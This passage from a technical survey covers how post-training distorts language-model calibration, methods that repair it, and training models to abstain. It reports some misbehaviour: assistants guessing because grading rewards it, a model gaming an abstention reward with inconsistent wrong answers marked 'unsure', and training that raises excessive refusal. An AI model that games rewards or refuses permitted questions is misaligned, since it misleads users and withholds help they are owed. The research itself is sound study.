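Suppose a model answers two groups of two-option questions and gets 90 per cent right in the first and 60 per cent in the second. Its confidence is also 90 per cent in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, so it is calibrated. Post-training then triples its log-odds, which cubes the odds. Its confidence rises from 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) to 99.9 per cent (729 to 1) in the first group, and from 60 per cent (1.5 to 1) to 77 per cent (about 3.4 to 1) in the second. A temperature of 3 divides the log-odds by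 3 and restores the original confidence in both groups.

Now suppose post-training pushes both groups to 99 per cent confidence instead. Temperature scaling cannot separate them, because it changes equal confidences equally. At best, it can give every answer a confidence of 75 per cent, the model's overall accuracy.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, before post-training | 0 | 0.70 |
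| 99.9% and 77%, log-odds tripled | 0.135 | 0.70 |
| The same, with a temperature of 3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a temperature of 4.2 | 0 | 0.50 |

The ECE falls to zero in both cases, but only the first recovers the original uncertainty. A lower ECE after temperature scaling is therefore weak evidence that the original uncertainty survived post-training, unless correct answers also tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

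Something close to the second case occurs in practice. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted a temperature to the confidence that an RLVR-trained model stated on medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed stated confidences of 50 to 100 per cent into a range of 50 to 62 per cent. The correction did not change how the answers ranked by confidence, so it did not help in choosing which ones to withhold.

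### From one temperature to many

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported a more encouraging early result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic and briefly looked at assistants made from them with RLHF. The assistants seemed badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations, as one would expect if RLHF had multiplied the log-odds by about the same factor everywhere. Kadavath and colleagues called it a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways a temperature couldn't fix.

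Later work has confirmed that adjusting the temperature often helps, but the best value depends on the task and the model. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, tested a temperature of 2.5 on Llama-2-Chat 70B across seven tasks, from logic puzzles to sentiment classification. This temperature was a strong baseline, though the best one varied widely between tasks. In content moderation, *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that the best temperature ranged from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model. Using each model's best temperature reduced its ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

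A temperature fitted in one domain can worsen calibration in another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four assistants on exam questions with temperatures fitted in a different domain. The ECE fell from 0.112 to 0.061 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.335 to 0.274 for Mistral-7B, but rose from 0.178 to 0.251 for a Llama-3.1 model and from 0.058 to 0.095 for Vicuna-7B. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token, because the shift after RLHF varies. They report calibration 10 to 50 per cent better than with earlier methods.

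These results count against the simplest form of suppression, in which one late step sharpens every answer equally, because a single temperature would reverse such a step. They are still consistent with a weaker form, in which the amount of sharpening depends on the kind of question.

### Retraining the assistant

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, take a different approach and train the assistant further. They trace its overconfidence to preference collapse. Let *y<sub>w</sub>* be the preferred response to a prompt *x*, *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one and π the model's probabilities. Collapse means that

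$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)+\pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

where the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer *y<sub>w</sub>*. If 70 per cent of people prefer one response, a collapsed model might give it 99 per cent of the probability that the two share. Xiao and colleagues argue that the habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

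They then ask when a model can regain calibration without losing accuracy. Of all the models with an ECE of zero, they take the most accurate as the target and use its accuracy, *a*\*, as a threshold. A model with accuracy *a* below the threshold is in the "calibratable" regime, where perfect calibration costs no accuracy. Above it, in the "non-calibratable" regime, some error must remain. They also define a target calibration error (TCE), the average distance between the model's option probabilities and the target's, and prove two bounds:

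$$C\,|a^*-a| \;\le\; \mathrm{TCE} \;\le\; 2\,|a^*-a|, \qquad 0 < C \le 1$$

The lower bound applies to every model, but the upper bound is guaranteed only for some model of that accuracy, so a badly trained model can exceed it. Since the TCE is never smaller than the ECE averaged over the answer options, a low TCE guarantees a low average ECE. Their diagram places the threshold at 60 per cent only as an illustration, and they leave open how to find it for a real network.

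The threshold is less informative than it looks, because no model above it is perfectly calibrated by definition. Yet on the usual measure, ECE, a model that answers 85 per cent of four-option questions correctly can get a perfect score of zero by assigning 85 per cent probability to its chosen answer every time. The two regimes therefore make more sense as a description of fine-tuning, which can improve calibration at first but damage it when pushed further for accuracy.

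For models in the first regime, Xiao and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT). They trained four assistants on 3,000 exam questions, using the log loss on the correct letter, then tested them on 2,000 more questions from the same sources and 2,000 science questions from a source outside the training data.

| ECE | Exam: before | Exam: temperature | Exam: CFT | Science: before | Science: temperature | Science: CFT |
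|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Accuracy on the exam questions rose by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the assistants did about as well as before on general requests. CFT in these runs was ordinary SFT on correct answers. Despite its name, it had no calibration term, because adding one made little difference. The earlier comparison of log loss and reward suggests that this kind of training favours accurate probabilities.

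A second version also trains on the text of the questions and adds a calibration term. At each pass, it sorts the questions into bins by confidence, computes the accuracy in each bin, and trains the model to match its top probability to that accuracy. Exam accuracy reached 83 to 85 per cent for three of the models and 60 per cent for Vicuna, with an ECE of 0.05 to 0.10. Gains of 17 to 23 points are surprisingly large for 3,000 training questions, and on the science questions this version was no more accurate than plain CFT.

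CFT also did poorly in a later test by a team that overlaps with the original one. Jin and colleagues applied it to the same four assistants with in-domain exam questions. The ECE stayed near 0.24 for all four, while temperature scaling lowered it to between 0.02 and 0.06. Accuracy ended up higher than in the original study, so the training may have pushed the models into the second regime. But Jin and colleagues had chosen each method's settings for low ECE, so the poor result suggests that the earlier success is fragile.

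In their own method, they train the weights together with a separate temperature and offset for each token. They choose these temperatures and offsets to keep predictions on held-out questions spread out. When they trained on general instructions, the method reduced the ECE on exam questions for all four assistants. Llama's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.105. Mistral's fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy also fell, from 59.8 to 51.6 per cent.

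### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Temperature scaling normally needs questions with known answers, but if the base model is well calibrated, its probabilities can be used instead of the answers. He and colleagues chose the temperature that brought the assistant's distribution over the options closest to the base model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With only five examples per task, this was the only method they tried that improved calibration on all seven tasks. They had described alignment as destroying the base model's calibrated predictions, because worked examples in the prompt didn't bring them back. If adjusting one number per task restores most of the calibration, "distorting" is probably a better word than "destroying".

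Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found a flaw in this approach. Suppose the base model prefers A and gives B 20 per cent, while the assistant chooses B. Those 20 per cent reflect the base model's doubts about B, but post-training has usually made the assistant more accurate, so B is right more often than that. Matching the two models on such questions pushes the temperature too high and makes the assistant underconfident. Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), therefore ignores questions on which the two models choose differently. With *p* for the base model's probabilities and *q*<sup>(τ)</sup> for the assistant's at temperature τ, the loss for one question is

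$$\mathcal{L}(\tau; x) = \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_{\text{base}} = \hat{y}_{\text{assistant}}\} \sum_i p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i^{(\tau)}(x)}$$

The indicator equals 1 when the choices agree and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues also state that if the base model gives the assistant's choice a probability below 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options, the best temperature for that question is infinite. This is true for two options but not always for four. The assistant might divide nearly all its probability between A and B, with A slightly ahead, while the base model gives A 20 per cent and B 80. An infinite temperature would then put 25 per cent each on C and D, to which both models give almost no probability. Disagreements do still push the temperature up, since it kept climbing when Luo and colleagues fitted it to disagreements alone.

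They fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU and averaged the results.

| Assistant | ECE before | Temperature from labels | DACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.078 |

The version with labels had only a small validation set for each subject, which may be why it did no better. DACA reduced the ECE of a Llama-3.1-8B model on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 0.149 to 0.046 after SFT, from 0.251 to 0.054 after DPO, and from 0.252 to 0.060 after a final stage of RLVR. The error was therefore almost as easy to correct after the later stages as after SFT.

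*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a new confidence for every answer instead of using a temperature. In the simpler of its two methods, re-evaluation, the assistant writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This works for free-form answers but requires running a second model each time.

The other method, projection, works from hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each token. Tan and colleagues run both models on the same questions and answers and record the states *h* in their final layers. They then fit a linear map from the assistant's states to the base model's:

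$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl\lVert W h_t^{\text{assistant}} + b - h_t^{\text{base}} \bigr\rVert^2$$

In use, the base model's output layer turns the mapped states into token probabilities. The rest of the base model is no longer needed, and the assistant still writes its answers in the normal way. Neither method requires knowing which answers are right. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ECE on four sets of factual questions and MMLU was as follows.

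| Questions | Before | Temperature from labels | Re-evaluation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.246 | 0.249 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.209 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.091 | 0.296 | 0.313 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.034 |

Across these five sets and three model families, re-evaluation reduced the average ECE by 56 per cent and projection reduced it by 50 per cent. Large errors remained on three of the sets, so a base model's confidence in an answer it did not produce is not always well calibrated. For Llama, a projection map trained on one set of factual questions worked about as well on the others, whereas a temperature fitted on one set gave an ECE that was on average 0.089 higher on the others. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels used to fit the temperature,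 since a temperature fitted where the model is usually right will be too low where it is usually wrong.

Another method is to blend the two models' weights, which requires no training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested this on several model families. For Llama-3.1-8B, a blend with 90 per cent of the weight on the assistant had an ECE of 0.074 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 0.198 for the assistant alone, and its accuracy was no lower. On graduate-level science questions, a 70 per cent blend reduced the ECE from 0.320 to 0.065 and raised accuracy from 29.1 to 33.0 per cent. However, models followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text as the base model's share increased.

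### What a successful repair implies about depth

A cheap repair shows that information about which answers are right survives somewhere. Where it survives depends on what the repair uses.

| Repair | Answer labels | Base model | What success implies about the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Yes | No | Its output still ranks answers, provided AUROC is above chance |
| CFT | Thousands, with retraining | No | Little, since the training may teach calibration afresh |
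| DACA | No | To choose the temperature | The same as for temperature scaling |
| BaseCal, re-evaluation | No | For every answer | Nothing |
| BaseCal, projection | No | To fit the map, then its output layer | Its final layer still holds usable information |
| Blending weights | No | Its weights | A small step back towards the base model can reverse much of the change |

DACA is better evidence that information about uncertainty survives post-training than its reliance on a base model suggests. Luo and colleagues also applied it to GPT-4o, whose base model is not public, using three small, unrelated base models instead. On MedMCQA, the ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. An unrelated 7-billion-parameter model can't contain uncertainty that GPT-4o lost, and it contributed only one number, so any information about individual questions came from GPT-4o's own probabilities.

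The Brier score shows that GPT-4o's confidence carried some information about which answers were correct. If its calibration error was all overconfidence, its accuracy was at most 79 per cent. Giving every answer the same confidence would then have produced a Brier score of at least 0.167. The score after correction was about 0.15, which is better because lower scores mean more accurate predictions.

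Re-evaluation alone doesn't show that the assistant kept any of its uncertainty, because it would work even if the assistant had lost all of it. But it does provide a useful comparison. On TriviaQA, the Brier score with a labelled temperature was close to the score with re-evaluation for Llama (0.170 and 0.172), Qwen2.5-7B (0.185 and 0.179) and OLMo-2-7B (0.194 and 0.195). The ECEs were similar too, so the base models can't have been much better at ranking the answers. On these questions, post-training seems to have removed little from the assistant's output except the correct scale of its confidence.

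On MMLU, the output probabilities seem to have lost more information. For Llama, the Brier score was 0.202 with a temperature fitted on labelled data and 0.147 with re-evaluation, although the ECEs were nearly equal. Projection scored 0.150 using only the assistant's hidden states, so the final layer apparently held information that the output probabilities expressed poorly. Part of the gap may come from how Tan and colleagues computed confidence, because DACA scored 0.180 for the same model. Projection also had a lower Brier score than DACA for OLMo (0.177 against 0.190) but not for Qwen (0.166 against 0.162).

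Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost" in post-training. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the assistant kept the base model's own signal. For a model whose states have 4,096 dimensions, the map has about 17 million parameters, and it could build a confidence estimate from anything in the state that correlates with question difficulty. A good control would be to fit the same kind of map from an unrelated assistant. If that worked equally well, the success of projection would be little evidence of what post-training preserved.

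CFT has a similar problem, because it resembles the relearning experiments discussed earlier but lacks a control that never had calibrated confidence. A few thousand labelled questions are enough to teach a model how often it is right about questions of that type, whether or not any old signal remains. So CFT is much weaker evidence for suppression than a temperature that restores calibration, even where CFT achieves a lower ECE.

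All these repairs apply to numbers computed from the network, and the assistant's wording can remain as confident as before. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) raised the sampling temperature to its maximum, and models still preferred phrases expressing certainty to phrases expressing doubt. However, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 gave in words were better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

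## How models are trained to say "I don't know", and how far the habit carries

The repairs above don't stop an assistant from answering questions it should decline, so developers who want it to abstain have to train it to do so. Whether this habit is shallow depends partly on how well it carries over to unfamiliar questions. If training has connected "I don't know" to the model's own uncertainty, the model should also abstain sensibly on subjects the training didn't cover.

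### The standard recipe

Many methods follow *R-Tuning* (2023), which builds its training data around the gaps in one model's knowledge. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. Researchers test the model on questions they have answers to, then label each question "known" if the model got it right and "unknown" if it got it wrong. They then use SFT to train the model to give the correct answer to known questions and say "I don't know" to unknown ones. The starting model is usually already an assistant. A DPO version uses pairs of responses to unknown questions, with "I don't know" as the better response and a wrong answer as the worse one.

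To score the result, researchers divide the test questions into those the model could answer before the training (known) and those it could not (unknown). The helpfulness score is the harmonic mean of the share of known questions the model still answers correctly and the share of its answers that are correct. The truthfulness score is the harmonic mean of the share of unknown questions on which it abstains and the share of its abstentions that fall on unknown questions. The harmonic mean of these two scores measures reliability from 0 to 100, and it is low if either score is low.

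### Noisy labels near the knowledge boundary

The labels are unreliable for questions near the boundary. If a model answers a question correctly in half of its attempts, a single attempt labels the question at random, so two questions about which the model is equally unsure may get opposite targets. An and colleagues also point to lucky guesses and responses that fail only because of their format. Contradictory targets make it hard to learn a consistent rule, and the model may abstain too much or too little.

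Taking more samples reduces the randomness, but the label then depends on how one combines them. If the model answers a question correctly one time in ten on average, ten samples will include at least one right answer 65 per cent of the time and will almost never include five. *REIN* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, counts a question as inside the boundary if any sampled answer is right, so it would usually treat this question as known, while a majority rule would treat it as unknown. *REIN* describes its boundary as an estimate that depends on the number of samples, the decoding settings and the current model.

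Another problem with SFT is that its labels describe the model as it was before training, and training changes the model. *REIN* avoids this by sampling from the current model as training goes on.

An and colleagues instead discard the doubtful cases. They train a probe on the model's hidden state at the last token of the question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The probe separates the hidden states with a plane, and they use a state's distance from the plane to measure confidence. They keep only the 25 per cent of questions farthest from the plane and label each by the side it falls on. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, this raised reliability from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1 on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions. For Qwen3-8B, the gains on four test sets were between 0.5 and 2.9 points. Gains of this size suggest that ambiguous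 cases are one problem among several, though An and colleagues call them the core bottleneck.

The probe results are more informative about how deep the changes go. The probe was applied to the model before any abstention training, and its labels for all the questions worked about as well as labels taken from marked answers. On TriviaQA, the probe's labels gave reliability scores of 75.7 for Llama and 73.3 for Qwen, compared with 74.4 and 75.0 for labels from marked answers. The starting models therefore already represented much of the distinction that abstention training teaches them to express, as the repurposing account requires.

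### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that assistants guess because most of the tests they face, like the usual RLVR reward, give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. They imagine a model A that signals its uncertainty correctly and never makes anything up, and a model B that is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B would score higher on most current benchmarks. They therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, since a few extra tests for false statements can't outweigh all the tests that penalise abstention.

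"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author. The prompt told the model to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates. The differences between the answers revealed an uncertainty that no single answer expressed.

They argue that the false statements begin in pre-training. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, they derive a minimum error rate for a base model. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in its training text, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be a poor model of the text. A well-calibrated base model therefore still produces falsehoods, which post-training could have taught it to withhold.

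The argument about grading is about incentives and isn't an experiment. Benchmarks are not usually the training objective, so the argument holds only to the extent that developers train models to do well on them. In RLVR, the reward is the objective, and researchers can change it and observe how the model's behavior changes.

### Rewards with three outcomes

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth more than abstaining when

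$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50 per cent, a penalty of 3 at 75 per cent and a penalty of 100 at 99 per cent. With no penalty, the model should always answer, as under ordinary RLVR. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. The developer chooses the threshold during training, although a prompt can also state one.

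The third outcome matters particularly for GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for its group. *TruthRL* (2025) compares the two kinds of reward. Suppose a model produces three wrong answers and one "I don't know". If the reward only separates right answers from everything else, all four responses score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If right answers score 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, the abstention scores above the group average of −0.75, so training makes it more likely.

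With those three scores, abstaining scores higher on average than answering whenever the model is right less than half the time, which may be true of most questions early in training. *KARL* (2026) describes how a model can then start abstaining on everything before it has explored the right answers. Once every response in a group is an abstention, they all score 0, no response is above average, and learning stops. *REIN* guards against this by penalising an abstention when another sample for the same question was right.

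In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B learned to abstain selectively under a reward that would seem to invite the same collapse: 1 point for a correct answer or an open expression of uncertainty, and 0 for an incorrect answer. It came to abstain on 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 27.5 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent in relative terms. If it had abstained at random on PopQA, it would have lost about 55 per cent of its right answers, so most abstentions must have replaced answers that would have been wrong. The paper's explanation, which would make this a case of repurposing, is that the smallest change in behaviour that earns the reward is to keep the confident answers and express uncertainty about the rest.

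### A stricter threshold or a sharper boundary

A model may abstain more often after training for either of two reasons. Suppose it has some internal confidence for each question and declines when that confidence is below a threshold. Training may have raised the threshold, so that the model declines more questions of every kind, or it may have changed the confidences so that they better separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

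The two changes look different if one measures both the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines and the share of answerable questions that it attempts. If confidence follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds of question, the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

$$d = z(\text{correct abstention rate}) + z(\text{attempt rate})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, a model with *d* = 1.5 that attempts 90 per cent of answerable questions declines 59 per cent of unanswerable ones. With a stricter threshold, it might decline 93 per cent and attempt only 50 per cent, and *d* would still be 1.5. To decline 93 per cent while still attempting 90 per cent, it would need a *d* of 2.8, which means a sharper boundary.

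Better accuracy on the questions a model still answers doesn't distinguish the two, because a stricter threshold also improves it, as long as the model tends to be more confident on the questions it gets right.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) reports both rates, using 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones are about features documented after the cut-off of the archive the models could retrieve passages from. A response counts as a correct abstention only if it admits that the information is missing. When asked about copper horse armour, a recent addition to the game, Qwen3 32B replied that there was no such item, so its response didn't count as a correct abstention.

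They tested three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models that had been further fine-tuned to abstain. Trust-Align 3B and 7B were trained with preference optimisation, and Abstain-R1 with reinforcement learning. The table adds *d*, calculated from the two rates. Attempt rates marked "about" are a model's accuracy on all answerable questions divided by its accuracy on those it attempted.

| Model, with retrieved passages | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | *d* |
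|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 1.8 |

Trust-Align's large gain in correct abstention seems to come from a stricter threshold for answering, and the model got worse at separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The questions that Trust-Align 3B declined were only somewhat harder for its starting model, which scored 43.2 per cent on them and 49.1 per cent on all the answerable questions. Part of the problem is that training taught the model to abstain whenever the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, whereas the benchmark also accepts answers from memory.

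Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved all three models along the existing trade-off rather than beyond it. But they define that trade-off by the best results of 40 other model configurations, many of them much larger models, so a 3-billion-parameter model could fail to beat those results and still have learned something about its own limits. With the prompt held fixed, Abstain-R1's training cut the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered from 24.3 to 12.3 per cent, and reduced its attempts at answerable ones by less than 3 points. This suggests that the model got better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The gain is smaller against the starting model's ordinary prompt, for which *d* was 1.6, so some of the training may only have made up for a prompt that suited the starting model badly.

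*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a similar mixture. On world knowledge, the model declined many more unanswerable questions, but its accuracy fell slightly and it wrongly declined more answerable ones, which the paper describes as a stricter threshold. In areas close to the training data, its accuracy rose and it wrongly declined fewer questions.

Retrieval made models much better at telling when to answer and when to abstain, without any training. Across the 40 configurations, giving models five retrieved passages raised average correct abstention from 17.1 to 56.4 per cent and average attempts at answerable questions from 90.6 to 97.3 per cent. On those averages, *d* rises from 0.4 to 2.1, a much larger improvement than any abstention training in the table produced.

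### From one set of questions to another

*R-Tuning* describes learned refusal as a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task and gets stronger when a model is trained on several tasks. An and Xu (2025) ran a harder test of this in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct only on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements about facts, and then tested it on ordinary trivia questions.

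| Method | Reliability, ParaRel | Reliability, TriviaQA | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 68.4% |
| No training, prompt asks for "sure" or "unsure" | 69.3 | 55.0 | 51.7% |
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 26.3% |
| SFT, labels from semantic entropy | 76.6 | 47.7 | 24.0% |
| GRPO, labels from semantic entropy | 73.9 | 65.0 | 47.3% |
| FiSCoRe, An and Xu's method | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.7% |

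R-Tuning had the best reliability on ParaRel but did worse on TriviaQA than a prompt with no training. The published scores allow a rough estimate of what happened, assuming the model learned no new answers. On both sets, it abstained on about three-quarters of the questions it had previously got wrong. But it also abstained on about half of the TriviaQA questions it had previously got right, compared with 14 per cent on ParaRel. A stricter threshold would also have increased abstention on the questions it had got wrong, so it was the model's ability to recognise questions it could answer that didn't carry over to TriviaQA.

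The training method seems to matter more than the labels. The two semantic-entropy versions used the same data, but the one trained with GRPO held up much better than the one trained with SFT. FiSCoRe, which carried over best, ties the reward to the model's own consistency. The model writes ten answers to each question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". The program groups answers with the same meaning, then rewards "sure" for answers in a group of at least five and "unsure" for the rest. Correct answers earn a separate reward. Without it, the model learned to earn rewards by giving inconsistent wrong answers marked "unsure", and ended up abstaining on almost everything.

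This pattern fits the prediction that abstention built on a model's existing uncertainty signal should carry over wherever that signal is reliable. SFT on fixed labels can succeed in a narrower way, by training the model to associate "I don't know" with features of the training questions that happen to correlate with failure.

The choice of training questions also matters. When An and colleagues used R-Tuning on TriviaQA with the same starting model, the trained model's reliability was 58.7 on Natural Questions and 63.5 on a set of science questions. The model that An and Xu trained on ParaRel scored 43.5 and 39.5 on the same two sets. The two groups marked answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but the habit seems to carry over better between question sets that share a format.

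### Abstention after ordinary post-training

Most assistants get no training designed to teach abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often they abstain anyway, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events, ask for a subjective judgement, leave the user's intention unclear or omit a necessary detail, as when someone asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating its weight. Unlike the recipes above, the benchmark mostly tests whether a model notices that a question can't be answered definitively, whatever the model knows.

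The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate, was generally high. Another model judged the responses. In a check on responses from two assistants, its judgements matched human labels 88 per cent of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 to see what each stage of post-training contributes. Tülu 3 is an open series of models, built from Llama 3.1 base models, with a published version after every stage.

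| Average over all datasets | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 8B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, 8B | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recall, 70B | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy, 70B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The base models already abstained on nearly half of the unanswerable questions, though these figures are the least certain because the check on the judge didn't include base models. SFT and DPO improved recall for most kinds of question. The exception was questions with missing context, for which recall fell sharply during SFT and ended post-training below the base model's level. This drop helps explain why the 8B model's average recall hardly changed during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT data contained few prompts with missing details. If so, the model learned from the rest of the data to answer such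 questions as asked.

They also report that RLVR degrades abstention, as we would expect from the argument about grading. But average recall fell by only 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.01 for the larger one, which is weak evidence given the judge's error rate. Recall fell much further in two assistants fine-tuned for long reasoning, from 0.66 to 0.46 and from 0.71 to 0.43. Changes to the weights may not fully explain these drops, since Thakur and colleagues found that turning on reasoning mode in 13 models, with the same weights and no retrieval, lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points.

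The post-training recipe affected recall more than model size did. Meta's assistant version of the 8B Llama 3.1 model had a recall of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for the final Tülu version of the same base model. Meta's 405B assistant was barely better than its 8B one, at 0.68.

### Tracing abstention to training examples

If the training data determine which questions a model declines, it should be possible to find the examples responsible. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. (They are not the team behind DACA.) For each example *z* in the SFT data, they estimated an influence score:

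$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

Here *f* is the average log-probability of the target responses to 300 queries that call for abstention, 𝓛 is the training loss on the example, θ is the model's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The score estimates how much *f* would change if the example counted slightly more in training. One high-scoring example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a response declining to give it. One low-scoring example pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison.

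Luo and colleagues then selected 2.5 per cent of the data from either end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses, then retrained each model from the same starting point. Deleting or doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions consistently raised abstention, and rewriting them as answers lowered it. Both effects were much larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

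Deletion probably failed because no small group of examples is essential. Many other examples may teach the same thing, or the base model may already tend to abstain on such questions, and deletion can't distinguish between these explanations. The influence scores might also have been wrong, but they must have identified something relevant, because rewriting the examples they picked out had an unusually large effect.

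Rewriting also worked for safety refusals in the one model tested, but it made excessive refusal worse. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the highest-ranked examples as refusals, the model's score on a test of excessive refusal fell from 0.516 to 0.252 (higher is better). They saw no comparable loss of precision for abstention.

The gains in abstention were also narrow. Abstention rose most on questions with no known answer or a false premise, which made up most of the 300 queries used for the ranking. It changed much less on subjective questions and those with missing context. Rewriting random examples had a smaller effect on the target questions, but the effect was spread more evenly across the other kinds. Changing one response in forty could therefore make a model decline more or fewer questions, but mainly questions of the kind used to choose the examples.

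## How the prompt changes whether a model abstains

Rewording the prompt can change how often a model abstains by as much as training does. The implications for how deep post-training goes depend on what the new prompt did. If it uncovered a disposition that training had masked, the model should behave much as it did before that training. If it set a new task, such as a bet at stated odds, the model should abstain more as the odds get worse. If it triggered a habit tied to a format, abstention should depend heavily on small changes in wording and hardly at all on the odds.

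### The stated-threshold rule

The penalties for wrong answers described earlier were training rewards, which the model never sees. A prompt can also state the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, then answering pays, as before, when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). To put that threshold at a chosen value *t*, the prompt has to state a penalty of

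$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

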